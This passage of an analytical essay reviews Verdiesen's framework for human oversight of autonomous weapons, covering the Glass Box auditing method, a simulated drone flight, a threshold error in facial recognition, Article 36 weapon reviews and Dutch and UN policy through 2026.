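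Wood responds differently to the loss of control in flight, arguing that people can exercise meaningful control entirely before launch. They can restrict a weapon's range, ammunition and types of target, and when and where it is used. Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. Its users could keep it away from farmland, or use it there only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. Mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery already depend on such precautions. A rule that humans must directly control every attack would also forbid existing anti-missile systems, which often have to react without a human.

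Wood places control in the column of Verdiesen's grid that covers the period before deployment, and does not think meaningful control is lost if there is no operator during the attack. This seriously challenges Verdiesen's claim that control is insufficient. But Wood assumes that states and soldiers act in good faith, and excludes weapons that keep learning during use. Wood also holds that someone who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently. If people can have control and still be grossly negligent, somebody has to check how they use that control, which strengthens Verdiesen's case for institutions.

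### Testing the framework

Verdiesen acknowledges that, for lack of time, she did not validate the framework with a structured scientific method. She did discuss it with academic, military and industry experts, improve it in response and publish it in peer-reviewed journals. She applied it to only one case, an armed aircraft in a tactical setting, and says that an operational or strategic scenario might reveal other problems. To fill the two gaps, she proposes the Glass Box, a method for checking a system's inputs and outputs against requirements, but she did not validate this method either.

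In a thesis, Schipper examined the framework in the Dutch army, where Verdiesen serves, using three policy documents and eleven semi-structured interviews with people in operational, legal and technical roles. Schipper found that international humanitarian law and clear lines of responsibility are deeply embedded in the army's culture, but that autonomous weapons expose three weaknesses. Before use, thorough legal reviews are hard to carry out. During targeting, people would delegate authority to weapons that cannot reliably comply with the law. After use, accountability erodes in the reviews.

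These findings only partly agree with Verdiesen's. She located both gaps during deployment and thought that the instruments before and after it could largely stay as they were, whereas Schipper found problems in all three phases. The nine Dutch instruments in Verdiesen's grid do not include the legal review of new weapons, although she discusses it in her recommendations. Schipper also defined autonomous weapons more broadly, to include those under human supervision, and this may explain some of the difference.

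Schipper concluded that the framework is useful for finding and organising problems of oversight but does not provide solutions. That seems fair, since the framework's main result is two empty blocks in its grid. Eleven interviews can show whether the categories make sense to people in the army, but not whether oversight would work in an operation.

Verdiesen suggests that value-sensitive design could become a control mechanism in the governance layer. Boshuijzen-van Burken also wants to use it for autonomous weapons, but expects practical difficulties. Much of the technology is secret, so designers may be able to discuss it with outsiders only in abstract terms. Military procurement is slow and poorly suited to repeated rounds of design, and the people who did the first round may have changed jobs before the next. The debate is also so polarised that critics and soldiers may not want to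 meet. By 2023, Boshuijzen-van Burken had found no published case of anyone applying all three steps of the method to an autonomous system.

The article also questions whether Verdiesen's survey measured values fairly. A car speeding towards a convoy may remind soldiers of real danger on a mission but is remote to most civilians, so the two groups may have been reacting to different things. An institution that wanted to judge weapons by society's values would also have to deal with this problem.

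Secrecy would hinder an independent body that monitors weapons during use at least as much, since the body would need access to current operations and not just to designs. Verdiesen calls it crucial to add a governance instrument at this point in the grid but leaves this to future research.

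## Checking a drone's flight against rules

Verdiesen's framework shows where oversight is missing, but an officer filling an empty block still needs to know what to check. In *Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment*, Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum (2021) observed that researchers had written a lot about accountability for autonomous systems but offered few methods for putting it into practice. They adapted a method from civilian AI, the Glass Box, and tried it on a simulated drone flight.

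### How the Glass Box works

In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) address the problem that people often cannot see how an AI system reaches its decisions. The technology may be hard to explain, or a company may want to protect its trade secrets. They point out that decisions by people and companies can be just as opaque, and that society deals with this through audits, contracts and monitoring. Their method similarly examines only a system's inputs and outputs.

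In the first stage, interpretation, the people involved agree on norms that express a value in a particular context, and then turn each norm into a concrete requirement. The paper's example is an AI system that decides on mortgages. Fairness between the bank and the customer might mean that the bank must grant a mortgage if the monthly payments are below 30% of the customer's expected income. Privacy might mean that customers tell the bank only what they tell the tax agency, so only that kind of data may enter the system. Meeting such a norm "counts as" respecting the value in that context.

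In the second stage, observation, someone compares the system's inputs and outputs with the requirements. The 30% norm is easy to check for a single customer. Checking that similar customers get the same decision is harder, because it requires data on many applications and a definition of "similar", which can itself introduce bias.

Aler Tubella and colleagues write that they can guarantee a system adheres to a value if its inputs and outputs stay within these limits. That is true only if the norms interpret the value well, and the researchers do not argue that their mortgage norms are the best ones. A norm can also stop working when circumstances change. For instance, a cap on mortgage interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate is very hard to maintain once that rate falls to zero. A more dependable benefit is that the method makes people write down how they interpret a value, so others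 can disagree with them.

### Adapting the method to drones

Verdiesen and colleagues apply the requirements to the people around the drone as well as to the drone. Operators may have to do safety checks, get authorisation and review the data afterwards. The norms also have to change with the mission, and Verdiesen wants everyone involved in the deployment to help write them, ideally with legal advice. She regards writing the norms as a form of oversight, because the organisation has to think about the risks of each new situation.

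She also adds a review stage, in which a forum holds someone accountable for violations and its findings inform the norms for the next mission. Her grid places interpretation before deployment, observation during it and review afterwards.

Verdiesen gives three reasons for treating the drone as a black box, a system whose internal logic nobody can inspect. Manufacturers often keep their software secret. The people who use the checks may lack the technical knowledge to understand the software anyway. And a method that ignores the software can work for many different systems. The disadvantage is that a check can show that a drone entered a forbidden area but not why. Verdiesen leaves that explanation to researchers in explainable AI.

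### The simulated flight

In the scenario, an unarmed autonomous drone gathers intelligence over an area before soldiers go in. It has to follow three rules:

- stay within the area of operation
- keep out of a restricted operating zone
- avoid an electronic-warfare threat, meaning an area where an opponent could disrupt its signals.

Planners translate these rules into GPS coordinates, which they can later compare with the route the drone took.

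Verdiesen modelled the procedures before and after the flight as coloured Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move from one state to another as people complete the steps of a process, and in a coloured one the tokens can also carry data. Roughly speaking, a positive check adds a token and a negative one does not, so the process cannot continue until someone solves the problem. Verdiesen chose this technique because it lets people examine a process before they build it, and making the model helps them understand it. She based the steps on conversations with experts at the Dutch Ministry of Defence and on an American military guide to unmanned aircraft. She had also interviewed two operators from the Dutch air force's drone squadron.

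The procedure before the flight runs as follows:

1. The planners check that they have a map and request one if they do not.
2. They check the weather and replan the mission if it is bad.
3. They check the area of operation, the restricted zone and the electronic-warfare threat. If they do not know the boundaries of the area of operation, for example, they request them.
4. They calculate a flight path.
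5. They ask for approval. If they do not get it, they have to deal with the reason before going on.
6. They request a drone, which flies the mission and then returns to the pool for the next one.

After the flight, people check by hand, in parallel, whether the drone kept to the three rules and whether it followed its planned path. They record the results in a debrief report, including any violations, which can serve as lessons for the next mission.

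It makes sense to check both whether a drone followed its planned path and whether it broke any rules. A drone that takes a detour within the area of operation deviates from its path but may break no rules, while a drone that follows a badly planned path exactly could still cross the restricted zone. Both checks need a reliable record of where the drone went. Electronic warfare can disrupt satellite navigation, so the record may be least reliable near the threat that the drone was supposed to avoid.

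### What the simulation leaves out

Verdiesen calls the simulation a toy example. In one chapter she concludes that it demonstrates that people can design a monitoring process to "implement" human oversight, and in the next she changes the verb to "guarantee". The first wording is fairer, because the simulation shows that someone can set rules before a flight and compare the flight with them afterwards, but not that a real unit would do this well under pressure.

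The drone has no weapons because some of the researchers were not comfortable working on an autonomous weapon. That is understandable, but leaving out weapons also leaves out the most difficult part of the problem. Anyone with a reliable track of the flight can see whether a drone crossed a line on a map, but coordinates cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate. Proportionality, one of the values that the expert panel marked as relevant, requires a judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

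Verdiesen based the drone's rules on existing operational norms, which the armed forces always have before a mission, rather than on the panel's values. She treated collecting values as outside the scope of the simulation. She is convinced that people could turn the panel's values into observable norms, but says researchers still have to find out to what extent. She suggests trying privacy next, for example when a drone gathers information near a village. Until someone does this, the empirical and technical parts of her dissertation remain largely separate, although value-sensitive design is supposed to connect them.

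The most important omission is that nobody monitors the drone in flight. Verdiesen assumes that communication is impossible, for example because equipment fails, an opponent disrupts the signals or the operator is unprepared. This is realistic for some missions. In a committee debate in the Dutch lower house, the member of parliament Erkens said that Russia and Ukraine both use AI to guide loitering munitions in the final phase of flight, to get around electronic disruption (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2026).

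But it also means that the simulation fills neither of the gaps that led Verdiesen to the Glass Box, the lack of an institution and the lack of an operator during deployment. Her grid places observation during deployment, but in the simulation people make all their checks before take-off or after landing. A check after landing lets the unit correct its procedures for the next flight if a surveillance drone strays, but it comes too late for the victims if a weapon attacks the wrong people. Verdiesen recognises that the Glass Box is meant to monitor systems during operations, and recommends studying a scenario in which communication works.

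The review stage in the example also falls short of her own idea of accountability. The forum is the mission debrief, which is part of the military's own process, and she names the drone as the "actor" whose conduct the forum discusses, but a drone cannot explain its conduct. To hold a human to account, the debrief would have to establish who set the criteria, who approved the mission and whether they should have foreseen the violation. The planning records could help with this, but the example does not include this step.

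Verdiesen also did not validate the simulation, although she describes two ways of doing so. Software could calculate every state the model can reach, which would show, for instance, whether a drone could ever take off without approval. This requires experience with particular programming tools. Alternatively, an independent researcher could ask experts in military drones whether the model matches real procedures. It would be best to do both, because a model can be free of logical errors and still not match real procedures.

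### An error in the 99% threshold

Verdiesen noticed that her framework lacked a way for the findings of a review to reach the people who write the next set of requirements. To add one, she borrowed a feedback model that Gigler and colleagues had based on a literature review and on practice at the World Bank. The model describes feedback by its purpose, participants, process, tools, and social and institutional environment.

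She illustrates the loop with the version of the road-clearing scenario in which the armed aircraft attacks three people because its facial recognition meets a 99% confidence threshold. During the review after the attack, the Ministry of Defence discovers that the software identified two of them with 100% confidence and the third with only 97%. The average is 99%, so the group meets the threshold although the third person does not.

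An outside auditing committee then examines the technical requirements and finds that the problem arose because the system applied the threshold to the group's average instead of to each individual. Both the requirement and the system have to change. Verdiesen does not specify who makes these changes, but she lists the companies that supply the software and the weapon among those involved. Finally, a committee for Article 36 reviews, the legal reviews that states carry out on new weapons, assesses the modified system before the armed forces use it again.

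The error would be worse in a larger group. If everyone else scores 100%, a group of three can average 99% with one person at 97%, and a group of ten can with one person at only 90%. Requiring the lowest score to be at least 99% would prevent this.

The example shows how much a small ambiguity in a requirement can matter, and it has different people find, explain and review the error. It also shows a weakness of the Glass Box. A check against the requirement as written would have passed this attack, because the average score was 99%. People found the mistake only because they looked at the individual scores and asked what the threshold was supposed to mean. They needed a record of those scores and an account of how the system combined them. A supplier that keeps its software secret might not provide either, which was one of Verdiesen's reasons for treating the system as a black box.

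Correcting the average would not make the identification reliable, because a confidence score is the software's own estimate and can be high when the software is wrong. Verdiesen says researchers still need to validate the feedback model for this use.

### Article 36 reviews and other recommendations

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law. Verdiesen cites research that found review procedures in at least nine countries, including the Netherlands, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, but few countries have a formal mechanism and their methods differ. In the Netherlands, an advisory commission follows a three-step process in which a working group does the review. The United States has a separate approval process for fully autonomous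 weapons, run by a committee of senior officials.

Verdiesen recommends that states draft an international standard for these reviews and share their best practices. She also thinks states should review autonomous weapons more often, because these weapons make decisions by themselves. Under her proposal, the committees that judge a weapon's legality before its first use would also follow up the findings of investigations and make sure the weapon's next version reflects them. She would like the participants to include representatives of industry, non-governmental organisations and citizens.

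A common standard would make reviews easier to compare, and repeated reviews could catch errors like the one in the 99% example. But states would still be reviewing their own weapons, and secrecy could make it hard to include outsiders. The reviews also happen before a weapon is used or between uses, so even a very good standard would not provide the independent oversight during deployment that Verdiesen finds missing.

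In her other main recommendation, she writes that autonomy "may require" the armed forces to reform their control instruments, and that they might need new training to give personnel the knowledge and skills to deploy these weapons responsibly. She also suggests that new institutions could serve as further controls. These suggestions are quite general, and she does not specify, for example, which rules of engagement should change or what the training should contain. She also recommends using value deliberation in civilian policy, and gives the examples of redeveloping a local park and reducing nitrogen emissions.

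### Dutch and UN policy since the dissertation

The Dutch government has similar concerns but has concentrated on international agreements. In a December 2025 letter to parliament, the ministers of defence and foreign affairs (2025) wrote that military AI raises questions about human judgement and compliance with the law of armed conflict, and that the Netherlands must not fall behind in the competition for AI capabilities. They pointed to a non-binding document, signed by 61 countries at a 2024 summit in Seoul, that covers explainability, traceability, reliability and human involvement. The Ministry of Defence was studying how to carry out the recommendations of an international commission on responsible military AI that the Dutch foreign minister had launched in 2023.

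According to the letter, the Netherlands hoped to reach consensus on several subjects as chair of the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons from 2024 to 2026. These included accountability and responsibility, a definition of these weapons, the role of human judgement and control, and possible prohibitions. The letter does not mention Article 36 reviews.

Brekelmans, then the defence minister, explained the government's reasoning in the committee debate of January 2026. He said there was no specific international law on military AI, so countries could not hold one another to agreed limits on its use. He wanted common principles, though he expected opponents not to respect them, and he did not want rules that would leave the Netherlands behind those opponents. Verdiesen's proposals could conflict with that last condition. A common standard for a review that many states already carry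 out would place little burden on the Dutch forces, but more frequent reviews could delay their weapons if other countries did not do the same.

The Netherlands had a different defence minister by May 2026 (Ministerie van Defensie, 2026), but it continued to chair the expert group. *Consensus in Geneva* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that 128 countries in the group reached consensus in September on a document that could lead to future rules, and that the Dutch government welcomed this as a significant breakthrough.

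On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed only to hold further talks to develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement left open whether the rules would be binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). The Associated Press emphasised the lack of a firm commitment in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Dutch ministers had written beforehand that it was important for states that develop or use autonomous weapons to take part. Their participation makes an agreement more relevant, but it also gives the states most opposed to binding rules a say in the outcome.

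The Geneva decision starts a process but does not yet establish what oversight states must provide. Negotiators could include a standard for weapon reviews in the new rules. States could also start developing one now, because parties to Additional Protocol I already have to conduct these reviews, and the United States, which is not a party, also conducts them.
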